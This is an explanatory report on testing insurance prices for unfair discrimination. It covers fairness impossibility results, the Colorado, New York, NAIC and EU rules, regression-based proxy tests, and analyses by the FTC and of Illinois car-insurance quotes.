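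The best-known impossibility result concerns yes-or-no outcomes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved it in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Suppose a model predicts each customer's probability of making a claim. Let b be the share of a group that claims, x the average prediction for those who do, and y the average prediction for those who don't. Calibration makes the group's average prediction equal to b:

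b = bx + (1 − b)y, which rearranges to b(1 − x) = (1 − b)y

Separation requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If b differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when x = 1 and y = 0, meaning the model predicts every claim perfectly and leaves no risk to insure. Calibration and separation are therefore incompatible in practice whenever the groups claim at different rates. A flat price, however, satisfies both parity and separation.

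Hansen and colleagues prove a related limit for tariff classes, whose group compositions must differ by at least a certain amount if everyone is priced at cost. If a regulator requires the classes to be more similar than that, premiums must move away from cost. The distance depends on the portfolio, so the theorem alone doesn't show that parity moves premiums far from cost. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* that no tariff can meet every criterion, so insurers need ways to measure how badly a tariff fails each one.

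### Four tariffs and the choice of approved factors

All four tariffs below collect 450,000 from the 1,000 drivers.

| Tariff | Average premium, A | Average premium, B | Gap | Loss ratio, A | Loss ratio, B | Same price for both groups at the same address? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate price | 560 | 340 | 220 | 100% | 100% | No |
| Unaware price | 528 | 372 | 156 | 106% | 91% | Yes |
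| Discrimination-free price | 510 | 390 | 120 | 110% | 87% | Yes |
| Flat price | 450 | 450 | 0 | 124% | 76% | Yes |

Each step down the table narrows the gap in premiums and widens the gap in loss ratios. The best-estimate price is the only calibrated one, and only the flat price satisfies demographic parity.

The last column shows which tariffs pass conditional demographic parity when the regulator has approved address as a rating factor. Any tariff based on address alone passes, because neighbors pay the same whatever their group. Even the stretched address price from the earlier comparison passes, although it leaves as large a gap as the best-estimate price does. Without approval of address, every tariff in the table except the flat price fails. If the regulator approves expected cost itself as a factor, the best-estimate price passes too, because people with the same expected cost pay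 the same under it.

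## How regulators turn the standard into a test

A regulator who wants insurers to prove that their prices are fair has to choose among these positions, then decide which groups to compare and how large a difference is too large. Colorado passed the first US statute of this kind in 2021 and drafted a detailed test two years later, but it still hasn't adopted the test.

### What Colorado counts as unfair

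The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* regulates external consumer data, meaning information that insurers use to supplement their traditional factors. Its examples include credit scores, purchasing habits, home ownership, education, court records and location. Insurers may not use such data, or models built on them, in a way that unfairly discriminates by a protected trait, such as race, national origin, religion, disability, sex, gender identity or sexual orientation. The ban covers pricing, marketing and claims handling but exempts most commercial policies. Life insurers don't have to test medical or family history that is directly linked to mortality unless a model combines it with external data.

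The statute's definition of unfair discrimination combines three conditions, each of which resembles a different position in the dispute. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the unaware price in the example portfolio, where the external data are the drivers' addresses.

| Condition | Closest position | Unaware price in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The data or model correlates with a protected trait | Proxy | City drivers are 60 percentage points more likely to belong to A |
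| Its use has a disproportionately negative outcome for the group | Parity | A drivers pay 156 more on average |
| That outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation" to the insurance practice, including losses and underwriting costs | Actuarial or proxy, depending on the reading | See below |

All three conditions must hold. An insurer may therefore use a factor that correlates with race, even if one racial group pays more than another, as long as losses and costs reasonably account for the difference. Legislators did not require equal outcomes, but they made unequal outcomes a reason to look further.

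The last condition doesn't specify what to compare. It could mean comparing the gap in premiums with the gap in costs. Group A drivers pay 156 more and cost 220 more, so the insurer passes. It would also pass with any other tariff in the earlier tables, since none has a gap above 220. The condition could also apply to the factor itself. Address would then fail, because 60 of its 260 reflects group membership. An actuary would choose the first reading and a supporter of discrimination-free prices the second. The statute also doesn't define "reasonable", and it left the method of testing to the state's insurance commissioner.

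### The draft test for life insurance

The Colorado Division of Insurance published a proposed test on September 27, 2023, according to Locke Lord's *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination* (2023). Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, a life insurer that uses external data would go through these steps:

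1. Estimate the race or ethnicity of everyone who has applied since the insurer began using external data. The insurer must use BIFSG (Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding), which works from names and addresses, and sort people into four categories: Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and white.
2. Fit a regression to the decisions to approve or deny, with a variable for each group other than white. The insurer may control for five things: policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
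3. Fit a second regression, with the same five controls, to the premium per $1,000 of cover.
4. Stop if a gap is not statistically significant, meaning that its p-value is .05 or more. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance if there were no real difference.) Also stop if the gap is below 5 percentage points for approvals or below 5% for premiums.
5. If a gap passes both thresholds, fit two more regressions to the same outcome using all the insurer's variables, one without race and one with it. Compare the coefficient, or weight, of each external variable in the two.

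If any external variable's coefficient differs between the last two regressions, the draft treats that variable, and any model that uses it, as unfairly discriminatory. The insurer must then take immediate steps to correct the problem.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to conditional demographic parity with five approved factors and a tolerance. The five factors don't include health, which life insurers rely on heavily. If diabetes is more common in one racial group and the insurer charges diabetics more, part of that charge will appear as a racial gap. Step 5 is closer to the proxy position, since it tests whether a variable's weight depends on leaving race out. No step compares premiums with claims, so the draft doesn't test calibration.

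### Where the draft is lenient and where it is strict

Because the test requires statistical significance, a small insurer can pass with a gap that would lead to further testing at a larger one. Suppose an insurer has 500 white and 50 Black applicants and approves 95% and 90% of them. The gap reaches the limit of 5 percentage points, but the p-value is about .15, so testing stops. With ten times as many applicants in each group and the same approval rates, the p-value is below .001 and testing continues. The draft reduces this problem a little by having insurers add each year's applications to the earlier ones. But an insurer with few minority applicants could still have a large gap for years before the test detected it.

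Read literally, the draft also uses an odd benchmark for the premium threshold. It compares a group's premium rate with the average for all policies, not with the rate for white customers. Suppose white customers pay $2.00 per $1,000 of cover, Black customers pay $2.12, and Black customers hold 30% of the policies. Black customers pay 6% more than white customers but only about 4% more than the overall average of $2.04, so testing stops. The larger the group's share of policies, the more its higher rate raises the average it is compared with.

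The final step is much stricter than the earlier ones, which are lenient. It sets no minimum size for a difference and doesn't test for significance. Almost any external variable would fail, because coefficients from two regressions on real data are rarely identical. The exception is an insurer whose variables reproduce its decisions exactly, because adding race then changes nothing. The direction of the difference doesn't matter either, so a variable would fail even if its coefficient grew when race was added.

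As a result, an insurer with an approval gap of 4.9 percentage points could keep every variable, while one with a gap of 5.1 might have to correct nearly all its external data. The correction might also miss the cause of the gap. If the gap came from medical history, the final regressions would include the medical variables, but only the external ones could fail. The insurer could then change a score based on purchasing habits, even if that score had hardly affected the gap.

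The draft also omits the statute's condition about losses. An insurer might show that an external variable predicts deaths equally well in every racial group, and the variable would still fail. The Division could reply that the five controls and the 5% tolerance already allow for a reasonable correlation with risk. That reading of the statute is possible, but it would replace evidence about the insurer's own claims with one fixed allowance for all insurers. Setting a minimum size for the difference in step 5 would remove the strangest results, but it wouldn't settle whether comparing coefficients can identify a proxy.

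### A duty to report on a test that doesn't exist

Colorado adopted rules on how insurers manage external data. They took effect for life insurers in November 2023, and the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended them to private car insurance and health plans from October 15, 2025. An insurer must put its board or a board committee in charge of oversight, keep an inventory of its external data and models, and have a process for complaints. It remains responsible for models it buys from vendors. For car insurers, external data now include telematics, the records of driving behavior that devices in cars collect. Each year an officer signs a report of no more than ten pages, and an insurer that can't attest to compliance must file a plan to correct the problem.

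The regulation is narrower than the statute because it requires insurers to look only for unfair discrimination by race. Insurers must remedy such discrimination if they detect it through testing requirements "established by the Division". The Division has established none, so nothing triggers this duty, although the statute's general ban on unfair discrimination still applies.

The annual report is supposed to describe the insurer's quantitative testing, but the Colorado Division of Insurance has repeatedly waived that part. Its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers for 2024 and 2025 only, and told them to expect the requirement in later years. On June 10, 2026, three weeks before the first annual reports from car and health insurers were due, the Division reissued the bulletin with no end date for the waiver. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*,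 the waiver now covers all three types of insurance until the Division adopts testing rules for them. There was no sign of an adopted rule by early December 2026.

There are therefore no results from an official Colorado test, public or confidential. Insurers may have run tests of their own, but the statute treats whatever they submit as trade secrets. The public can't obtain the documents through open-records requests, and people who sue an insurer can't use them as evidence. The commissioner may publish combined or anonymized data but doesn't have to. The Division also had to tell legislators each year about any rate changes caused by the ban, but that requirement expired in July 2025. By contrast, the insurance department in Washington, D.C., has published a comparison of car insurance premiums by race.

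Insurers objected to Colorado's approach before the draft test appeared. In Morelli's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*, an actuary at the American Council of Life Insurers calls an early version of the management rules "extremely prescriptive" and says they would require too much information to allow useful analysis. The law firm Debevoise criticizes the draft test itself in *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), arguing that estimating race with BIFSG introduces a significant error rate.

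The American Academy of Actuaries pointed out that life insurers have traditionally used sex and disability to assess risk, and asked when doing so would become unfair, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado Aims to Prevent AI-Driven Discrimination in Insurance*. The draft regulation partly answers this by allowing gender as a control, so a premium difference that gender explains doesn't count as a racial gap. But neither the draft nor the adopted regulation explains how to test for unfair discrimination by sex or disability, even though the statute names both.

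### New York's three steps

New York's approach is more flexible. In July 2024 its Department of Financial Services issued a circular letter, which explains how the department interprets existing law but doesn't change that law. Debevoise's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024) explains that the letter covers only underwriting and pricing, but for every type of insurance. Unlike Colorado's law, it also applies to AI systems that use no external data. Under the letter, insurers should test a system before using it, at least once a year afterwards, and whenever they make a material change.

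The assessment has three steps:

1. Check whether the system has disproportionate adverse effects on similarly situated customers or on members of a protected class. If it doesn't, stop.
2. If it does, look for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. If there is none, change the system and start again.
3. If there is one, search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would reasonably meet the insurer's business needs. If one exists, adopt it and test again. If not, repeat the search at least once a year.

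Step 1 can mean outright or conditional parity, depending on whom the insurer compares. In the example, the unaware price fails outright parity because A drivers pay 156 more on average. If "similarly situated" customers are those who live in the same place, the price has no adverse effect, because neighbors pay the same. Step 2 lets the insurer give an actuarial explanation, which here could be the higher cost of city driving.

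Step 3 goes further than Colorado's definition, under which an insurer can stop once losses explain the gap. The discrimination-free price is an obvious alternative, since it narrows the gap from 156 to 120. The insurer could answer that this price is less accurate and that it might lose some of its country drivers by charging it. The letter doesn't say how much accuracy or business an insurer should give up for a smaller gap, so two insurers could reach opposite conclusions from the same figures.

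Under the letter, insurers should also assess whether external data act as a proxy for a protected class. Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2024), in *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance*, describe this as a check for correlation with the class. An insurer that finds a correlation has to consider whether it needs the data for a legitimate business purpose. On a broad reading, every correlated variable is a proxy. Debevoise prefers a narrower reading, in which a variable is a proxy only if its predictive power comes largely from its association with the class.

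Addresses correlate strongly with the group in the example, so they are a proxy on the broad reading. They are probably not a proxy on Debevoise's reading, because 200 of the 260 remains when the group is held constant. Under that reading, the insurer could keep charging the full 260.

### One set of approvals, several measures

New York suggests six kinds of measurement and encourages insurers to use more than one. Most work better for approval decisions than for premiums. The table shows four of the six, plus the gap used in Colorado's draft, for an insurer that approves 95% of 5,000 white applicants and 90% of 500 Black applicants.

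| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in approval rates (Colorado's draft) | 95% − 90% | 5 percentage points |
| Adverse impact ratio | 90% / 95% | 0.95 |
| Denial odds ratio | (10/90) / (5/95) | 2.1 |
| Standardized mean difference | 0.05 / 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Significance test | Two approval rates | p below .001 |

The gap looks small by the adverse impact ratio, which is well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but large by the odds ratio, because a Black applicant's odds of denial are about twice a white applicant's. The standardized mean difference divides the gap by the typical spread of outcomes within the groups. It is 0.19, which is small by the usual convention. The significance test shows only that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

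New York also suggests measuring how a small change in a variable affects the chance of a bad outcome and identifying which variables drive a disparity. None of the six methods compares premiums with claims, so an insurer could apply all six without learning whether its prices are calibrated.

Alvarez and colleagues note that the letter sets no statistical thresholds. That avoids the sudden change at 5 percentage points in Colorado's draft, and an insurer can choose measures that suit its product. But an insurer could emphasize the adverse impact ratio and play down the odds ratio, and a regulator would struggle to compare companies that chose different measures. The qualitative part of the assessment provides some check, because insurers must also be able to explain how their variables logically relate to the customer's risk.

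### Objections to New York's approach

In *CR Comment Letter on NY DFS Circular on Use of AI* (2024), Consumer Reports called New York's proposal a significant step but asked the state to require insurers to search proactively for less discriminatory algorithms and use them. Under the final letter, an insurer begins the search only after it has found an adverse effect and explained it. A proactive duty would help customers when an insurer's chosen measure misses a disparity. It would also need a clearer rule on how much accuracy an insurer must give up, because some alternative with a smaller gap nearly always exists, even if it is only charging everyone the same price.

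In response to the proposal, the American Academy of Actuaries objected that insurers have difficulty obtaining information on creed, religion, national origin and gender identity, so they can't readily compare those groups. The final letter limits testing to traits that insurers can determine from their existing data or reasonably infer by accepted statistical methods. Debevoise thinks that in practice this means race and perhaps sex. Insurers don't have to ask customers for more information, but the test gives little protection to groups whose membership is hard to infer.

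Others object to any test that starts from group outcomes. Carlton Fields' *NY DFS Delivers an Icy Blast to Insurers Using External Data Sources*, about an earlier New York letter on life insurance, presents an actuarial argument against the disparate impact standard, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its effects on a group. The argument is that regulators would end up banning important risk factors, that even one such ban would make rates unfairly discriminatory in the traditional sense, and that adverse selection would become "rampant".

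If unfair discrimination means any departure from expected cost, then the claim about rates follows. The prediction about adverse selection is less convincing, because a ban that binds every insurer gives no rival an advantage. Under New York's letter, an insurer can also keep a predictive factor if it has a legitimate explanation for using it and finds no suitable alternative.

### The NAIC's bulletin and pilot

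Most states that have acted on insurers' use of AI have followed the NAIC rather than writing a test. The NAIC adopted a model bulletin in December 2023, and Alvarez and colleagues counted 13 jurisdictions that had issued it with few or no changes by July 2024. The bulletin requires insurers to have a written program to ensure that their AI systems comply with existing law, and lists the documents that regulators may request. For prices, existing law usually means the traditional rate standard, so the bulletin implies the actuarial criterion, along with any bans the state already has on particular factors. In its magazine, the Casualty Actuarial Society describes Colorado's rules as more prescriptive.

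In March 2026 regulators in 12 states, including California, Colorado, Connecticut and Florida, began testing an evaluation tool, a common set of questions about insurers' AI. Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* describes four parts, which cover how much AI a company uses, how it governs those systems, the details of high-risk systems, and the data behind the models. By August the NAIC had renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, according to its *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). In September the NAIC widened the pilot to machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*.

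Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that industry groups had heavily criticized the project before it began. One worry about such questionnaires is that regulators will come to treat the questions as rules. Minutes from the NAIC (2026) mention a proposal to state that parts of the governance assessment are not intended to create new requirements. That reassures insurers, but it also means the tool is mainly a way to find out what they do. A regulator could learn that a company tests its pricing model for bias and still have no common standard for judging the result. The answers are unlikely to become public because the states are relying on their examination powers to keep them confidential.

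### Connecticut and the European Union

Connecticut may soon ask for more than the model bulletin does. The Connecticut Insurance Department issued its own version of the bulletin, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024), in February 2024. On December 4, Rodriguez (2026) reported in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* that a new proposal would require ongoing testing of AI in those two areas, along with ways to halt unauthorized actions by AI systems. The proposal's effect on fairness would depend on what the state tells insurers to measure, because an insurer could test a model for accuracy every month and never compare protected groups.

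The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems as high-risk if insurers use them to assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The classification does not cover car or home insurance. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and insurers must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use such a system. The Act sets no permitted gap between groups and no formula for a fair premium, so insurers have to look for the criterion in existing discrimination law, such as the EU's ban on pricing by sex. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties for life and health insurance until December 2, 2027.

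## Whether a test can tell a proxy from a real predictor of risk

To look for proxies, the last step of Colorado's draft test adds race to a regression and checks whether the weights on other factors change. This comparison can separate a proxy from a real predictor of risk, but only if the regression explains what policyholders cost the insurer. The regression in Colorado's draft explains the insurer's own decisions and prices instead, so it cannot make this distinction.

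### How the comparison works

If adding the protected attribute to the regression shrinks a factor's weight, the original weight included part of the attribute's effect. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, made comparing the two weights part of a method for removing proxy effects. They proposed the method as an alternative to banning contentious variables such as ZIP codes and credit scores, because a ban reduces accuracy more.

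Adding the protected group to a regression of the example portfolio's claims on address lowers the weight on a city address from 260 to 200. As in the earlier calculation of the proxy effect, the drop of 60 equals the weight on the group (100) times how much more common the group is at city addresses than elsewhere (60 percentage points).

Whether the test can tell a proxy from a real predictor depends on what else is in the regression. Suppose the difference of 100 between the groups comes entirely from mileage. High-mileage drivers cost 200 more than low-mileage drivers, and 75% of A drivers and 25% of B drivers have high mileage, wherever they live. The average costs in the portfolio are the same as before. If the regression leaves out mileage, adding the group still lowers the city weight from 260 to 200. If it includes mileage, the city weight is 200 with or without the group, because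 mileage already explains the difference between the groups. If the insurer already charges for mileage, the regression without it shows a proxy effect that isn't in the insurer's prices. The regression therefore has to include every factor that the insurer uses.

### Why the outcome matters

Suppose the analyst has no claims data and runs the same test on premiums. One insurer prices by address alone and charges 580 in the city and 320 in the country. Of the 260 it adds for a city address, 60 is a proxy effect. A second insurer records mileage and charges 250 for a low-mileage country driver, plus 200 for a city address and 200 for high mileage. Its charge for a city address contains no proxy effect.

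| Tariff | Factors in the regression | Proxy effect in the city charge | City weight without group | City weight with group | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address only | Address | 60 | 260 | 260 | 0 |
| Address and mileage | Address | 0 | 260 | 200 | 60 |
| Address and mileage | Address and mileage | 0 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The test clears the tariff that uses the proxy and flags the one that doesn't. In the first row, address explains every premium exactly, so the group has nothing left to explain and no weight can change. In the second row, the weight changes because the analyst left out mileage, which the insurer charges for and which tends to be higher in group A.

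The weights can also shift when the regression includes the right factors but combines them differently from the insurer's formula. Insurers usually multiply relativities together, and some use decision trees, so a regression that adds up the factors will miss part of the price. If the missing part correlates with race, adding race can change the other weights. So when the outcome is the premium, a shift is a sign that the regression has failed to reproduce the pricing formula. It doesn't show that a factor predicts claims only because it reveals race.

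This is a basic problem for the draft test in the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, which fits linear regressions to premium rates. A life insurer that adds up a charge for each variable would see no change, however much its external data stand in for race. An insurer that multiplies its charges would probably see small changes in many variables, and any difference is enough to fail the test. Two insurers with nearly the same prices could therefore get opposite results because they wrote their formulas differently.

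The draft uses logistic regression to model the probability that an applicant is approved. If an insurer's rules perfectly separate approved from denied applicants, the regression has no finite best-fit weights to compare.

Using deaths as the outcome would fix the logic but would be hard. Few life insurance customers die soon after they apply, and an insurer that has just bought a new data source has no deaths to compare it with unless it can score past applicants. Prices and decisions are available immediately, which may be why the draft relies on them.

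### The Federal Trade Commission's test on claims

US regulators have run the comparison on claims at least once. In 2003 Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study credit-based insurance scores, which condense a person's credit history into a number that insurers use to predict claims. For the FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), five companies with 27% of the US car insurance market supplied records of policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001. The FTC added race and ethnicity, mainly from Social Security records, and the median income of each driver's neighborhood. It sorted drivers into ten equal bands by score and modeled their claims, controlling for other factors such as age and driving history.

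Both conditions for a proxy effect were present. About 26% of Black drivers fell in the lowest tenth of scores and 3% in the highest. Claims also differed between groups when the model included the other factors but not the score. Black drivers' claims cost 48% more than white drivers' for bodily injury liability (injuries to other people) and 43% more for collision damage to the driver's own car. The difference was not significant for damage to other people's property.

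The FTC first found that scores predicted claims within each racial and ethnic group, so scores could not be only a stand-in for race. The FTC then added race, ethnicity and neighborhood income to the model. The table compares drivers in the lowest tenth of scores with those in the highest tenth. A ratio of 2.20 means that the lowest tenth cost 2.20 times as much, and the last column gives the share of the extra cost that disappeared when the FTC added these variables.

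| Type of cover | Ratio without race, ethnicity and income | Ratio with them | Share of extra cost that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury liability | 2.20 | 2.10 | 8% |
| Collision | 2.03 | 1.93 | 10% |
| Comprehensive (theft, fire, hail) | 1.95 | 1.74 | 22% |

For property damage liability, the controls barely changed the weights on the score, as one would expect when Black and white drivers have similar claims.

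The score therefore kept most of its predictive power when the controls were added. The FTC also measured how much each factor changed the average predicted claims of Black and Hispanic drivers, then repeated the calculation using the factor's weight from the model with the controls.

| Factor added to the model | Black drivers, without controls | Black drivers, with controls | Hispanic drivers, without controls | Hispanic drivers, with controls |
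|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-based score | +10% | +8.9% | +4.2% | +3.5% |
| Claims risk of the area | +5.4% | +4.7% | +3.3% | +2.2% |
| Years with the insurer | +0.4% | +0.1% | +2.4% | +1.9% |
| Earlier claims | +2.4% | +2.2% | +0.3% | +0.2% |

By this measure, the proxy effect of the score was 1.1 percentage points for Black drivers and 0.7 for Hispanic drivers. The FTC called this effect small and found that ordinary factors had proportionally similar ones. For Hispanic drivers, a third of the effect of area risk disappeared, compared with a sixth of the effect of the score. Anyone who would ban credit scores because of their proxy effect would have to explain why insurers should still be allowed to use location.

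The FTC built a new score that controlled for race, ethnicity and income to remove the proxy effect. The new score used 13 of the same 15 credit variables, and its accuracy and racial differences were almost unchanged. When the FTC instead avoided variables that predicted race, the share of Black drivers in the lowest tenth of scores fell from 27% to 14%, but the score predicted claims much less accurately.

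The FTC could not establish why credit-based insurance scores predict claims. Careful people may both pay their bills on time and drive safely. People short of money may be more likely to claim for small damage, or people with low scores may share cars, which would then be driven more miles. If mileage is the explanation, the score is partly a stand-in for mileage, and a test for racial proxies wouldn't reveal that.

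### How far to trust the FTC's figures

Pamela Jones Harbour, one of the FTC's five commissioners, voted against the report because of its data. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour* (Harbour, 2007), she objected that insurers had voluntarily supplied the records from an industry-sponsored study, when the FTC could have compelled them to hand over more. The companies had removed anything that would link a record to a particular insurer, so nobody could check whether the selection was biased. The majority wrote that the companies had assured the FTC in writing that the data were reliable, but Harbour quoted a 2005 letter in which the FTC said it had been unable to get such assurances.

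The records also lacked some characteristics that insurers use to sort customers into price tiers, and the analysis didn't use individual customers' premiums. Minority and poor drivers were underrepresented, so the FTC gave their records more weight. Harbour thought the true proxy effect might be larger than the report's estimate.

The faults in the data may bias the estimate in different directions. Errors in the race data would tend to hide part of a proxy effect, because controlling for an inaccurate measure of race removes only part of the score's effect that is due to race. The missing information on location may have had the opposite effect. The FTC based its measure of area risk on accidents, so it was a poor guide to theft, which comprehensive insurance covers. Race may therefore have picked up differences in theft between neighborhoods, and the 22% in the table may be too high.

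Consumer groups read the same results differently. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2007), the FTC had found that scoring was a proxy for race even though the FTC had used data "handpicked by the industry". Both descriptions fit the figures, because scores had a proxy effect but it accounted for a small part of their predictive power. The policies are about 25 years old, so the figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect in current models.

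### What 34 Illinois insurers charge

Outsiders don't have claims records for individual drivers, so they have to work with prices. ProPublica used quotes for an imaginary teacher with excellent credit who drove a 2016 Toyota Camry about 13,000 miles a year. It measured risk in Illinois by the state's figures on liability claims from 2012 to 2014. It analyzed Chicago separately because a 1972 law makes each company charge the same price for bodily injury cover throughout the city. In Chicago, 8 of the 34 companies charged at least 10% more in risky minority ZIP codes than in similarly risky white ones, compared with 33 in the rest of the state.

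In May 2026, Huang and Hooker reanalyzed the quotes for 923 ZIP codes, 104 of which were at least half nonwhite. The average quote was 35% higher in those areas than in the others ($482 versus $356), while average claims were only 12% higher. They then tested conditional demographic parity, with a ZIP code's average claims and whether it was in Chicago as the approved factors. Every company's quotes were still higher in minority areas, by $34 to $158 a year, or 9% to 43%.

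Huang and Hooker used equivalence testing to decide whether a gap was too large. Drug regulators use the same method to check that a generic medicine works like the original. Equivalence testing starts from the assumption that the gap is too large, rather than that there is no gap, as in an ordinary significance test, so the company has to show that the gap is small enough. The company passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap (the range of gaps that fit the data reasonably well) lies within the tolerance, and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval straddles the limit, the result is "insufficient information".

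The difference matters most for small companies. The insurer in the earlier example approves 95% of 500 white applicants and 90% of 50 Black applicants. Colorado's draft would end the testing there because the gap isn't statistically significant. But the 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2 points in favor of Black applicants to 12 points against them. Under equivalence testing with a tolerance of 5 points, the insurer would need more data to pass.

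Huang and Hooker required companies to meet two tolerances, which gave very different results.

| Tolerance for the gap in quotes | Pass | Fail | Insufficient information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the average quote, or $18.51 | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| A ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 | 17 | 9 | 8 |

All 34 companies failed overall because none met the 5% limit, though half would have passed under the looser one. Huang and Hooker attribute the 0.80 ratio to Colorado, but it comes from the four-fifths rule in employment law. Colorado's draft doesn't include the ratio and covers only life insurance.

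### Standard errors for a fixed formula

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample, and the usual standard error formula treats whatever a regression can't explain as random noise. That makes sense for claims, because two identical drivers can have different luck. But an insurer's website gives the same driver the same quote every time, so the unexplained part of a quote comes from parts of the insurer's pricing formula that the regression leaves out, such as territory boundaries. The resulting errors may be much larger in some kinds of ZIP code than in others, which the usual standard error formula doesn't account for.

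Huang and Hooker instead use a formula that accounts for where the errors are large. For the parity gaps, the corrected standard errors ranged from 31% smaller than the usual ones to 78% larger. Nobody could have predicted the direction of the correction, but the gaps were big enough to detect with either formula.

The correction had a much larger effect on the proxy test. An analyst who compares a factor's weight in two regressions needs the standard error of the difference. Both regressions use the same quotes, so a sample that raises one weight nearly always raises the other. Huang and Hooker say that standard practice ignores this and treats the two weights as if they came from separate samples. Suppose each weight has a standard error of 10 and the correlation between them is 0.99. The standard error of the difference is then 1.4, but treating the weights as independent would give 14.

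In the Illinois data, the correction cut the standard error of the shift by 92% on average. None of the 34 companies had a statistically significant shift under the old formula, but all of them did under the corrected one. Huang and Hooker flagged only the 16 companies whose shift was also more than 10% of the original weight.

The FTC had already avoided this mistake in 2007. It drew 500 new samples from its own records, refitted the models to each, and measured how much the difference between the weights varied. This procedure automatically accounts for the correlation.

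### What the 16 flags mean

The new formula tests whether a shift is larger than chance would produce. It can't show that the shift is evidence of a proxy, and in Illinois there are good reasons to doubt that it is.

Huang and Hooker could test only one factor, the state's figure for average claims in each ZIP code. The insurers had their own data and territories. The state's figure measures cost, and Huang and Hooker used it as an approved factor in their parity test. Calling it a proxy for race would suggest that insurers should give less weight to what claims cost.

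The regressions also use quotes as the outcome, not claims. They explain only 44% of the variation on average, so the analysis leaves out much of what goes into the pricing formulas. As with the insurer that charged for mileage, omitted factors can produce a shift whether or not they are legitimate.

The proxy test also adds little to the parity test. By the rule given earlier, each company's shift is its parity gap multiplied by the link between a ZIP code's average claims and its racial makeup. That link is the same for every company because they all faced the same ZIP codes, and Huang and Hooker's tables imply a value of about 0.09. Every company with a gap in quotes must therefore also have a shift.

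Dividing the shift by the original weight can reverse the ranking. USAA Casualty had the second-smallest parity gap, at $35, and was flagged with a shift of 11.5%. State Farm Mutual had a gap of $92 but wasn't flagged, because its shift was 7.4%. The tables imply that where average claims are 10% higher, State Farm's quotes are nearly 3% higher and USAA Casualty's less than 1% higher. USAA Casualty's shift is a larger percentage mainly because its quotes rise so little with the state's figures.

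The number of flags also depends heavily on the 10% threshold, which Huang and Hooker describe as their own judgment. A 5% threshold would flag all 34 companies, and a 15% threshold would flag only three. The 34 results also aren't independent, because the companies belong to 15 groups and some sister companies have nearly identical quotes.

The parity result is more informative. At every company, a driver with the same record pays more in minority areas than in white areas with similar average claims. But Huang and Hooker use the data to illustrate their method, not to judge any insurer. They had only one driver profile, two control variables and averages for whole ZIP codes, and the claims figures were several years older than the quotes.

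### The industry's reply

Lynch (2017), in *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible*, argued for the industry's Insurance Information Institute that ProPublica had compared one driver's premium with the claims of everyone in the area. Suppose everyone in a white ZIP code drives 10,000 miles a year, which costs an insurer $200 per driver, and everyone in a minority ZIP code drives 5,000 miles, which costs $100. An insurer that would charge a high-mileage driver $200 in either place treats that driver equally. But the premium equals average claims in the white area and is twice average claims in the minority area, so by ProPublica's measure the insurer discriminates.

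The arithmetic is right, and the objection applies to Huang and Hooker's parity test as well. WTTW reported that the Illinois Department of Insurance also called ProPublica's method incomplete and oversimplified. ProPublica and Consumer Reports, which had worked on the investigation together, said that Lynch's criticism contained errors, according to Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017). ProPublica had also repeated its analysis for 44 driver profiles, with similar results. That shows the teacher wasn't unusual, but ProPublica still made the same comparison with an area's average claims for each profile.

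Whether the objection explains the gap depends on how drivers in minority areas differ from those elsewhere. The measure exaggerates the disparity if they drive less, as in Lynch's example, but understates it if they have characteristics that insurers associate with higher claims, because the area's claims then make the location look riskier than it is. The FTC's results on credit suggest an understatement, since Black and Hispanic drivers had lower scores on average and the teacher has excellent credit.

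Lynch's point about policy limits favors the industry. Insurers pay out less on policies with lower limits, so an area where many people buy them looks cheap to insure. The FTC found that Hispanic and Asian drivers had low average liability limits, and the Illinois claims data were not adjusted for limits. The teacher's policy has the same limits everywhere, so it could look overpriced in such an area even if the insurer had priced it correctly.

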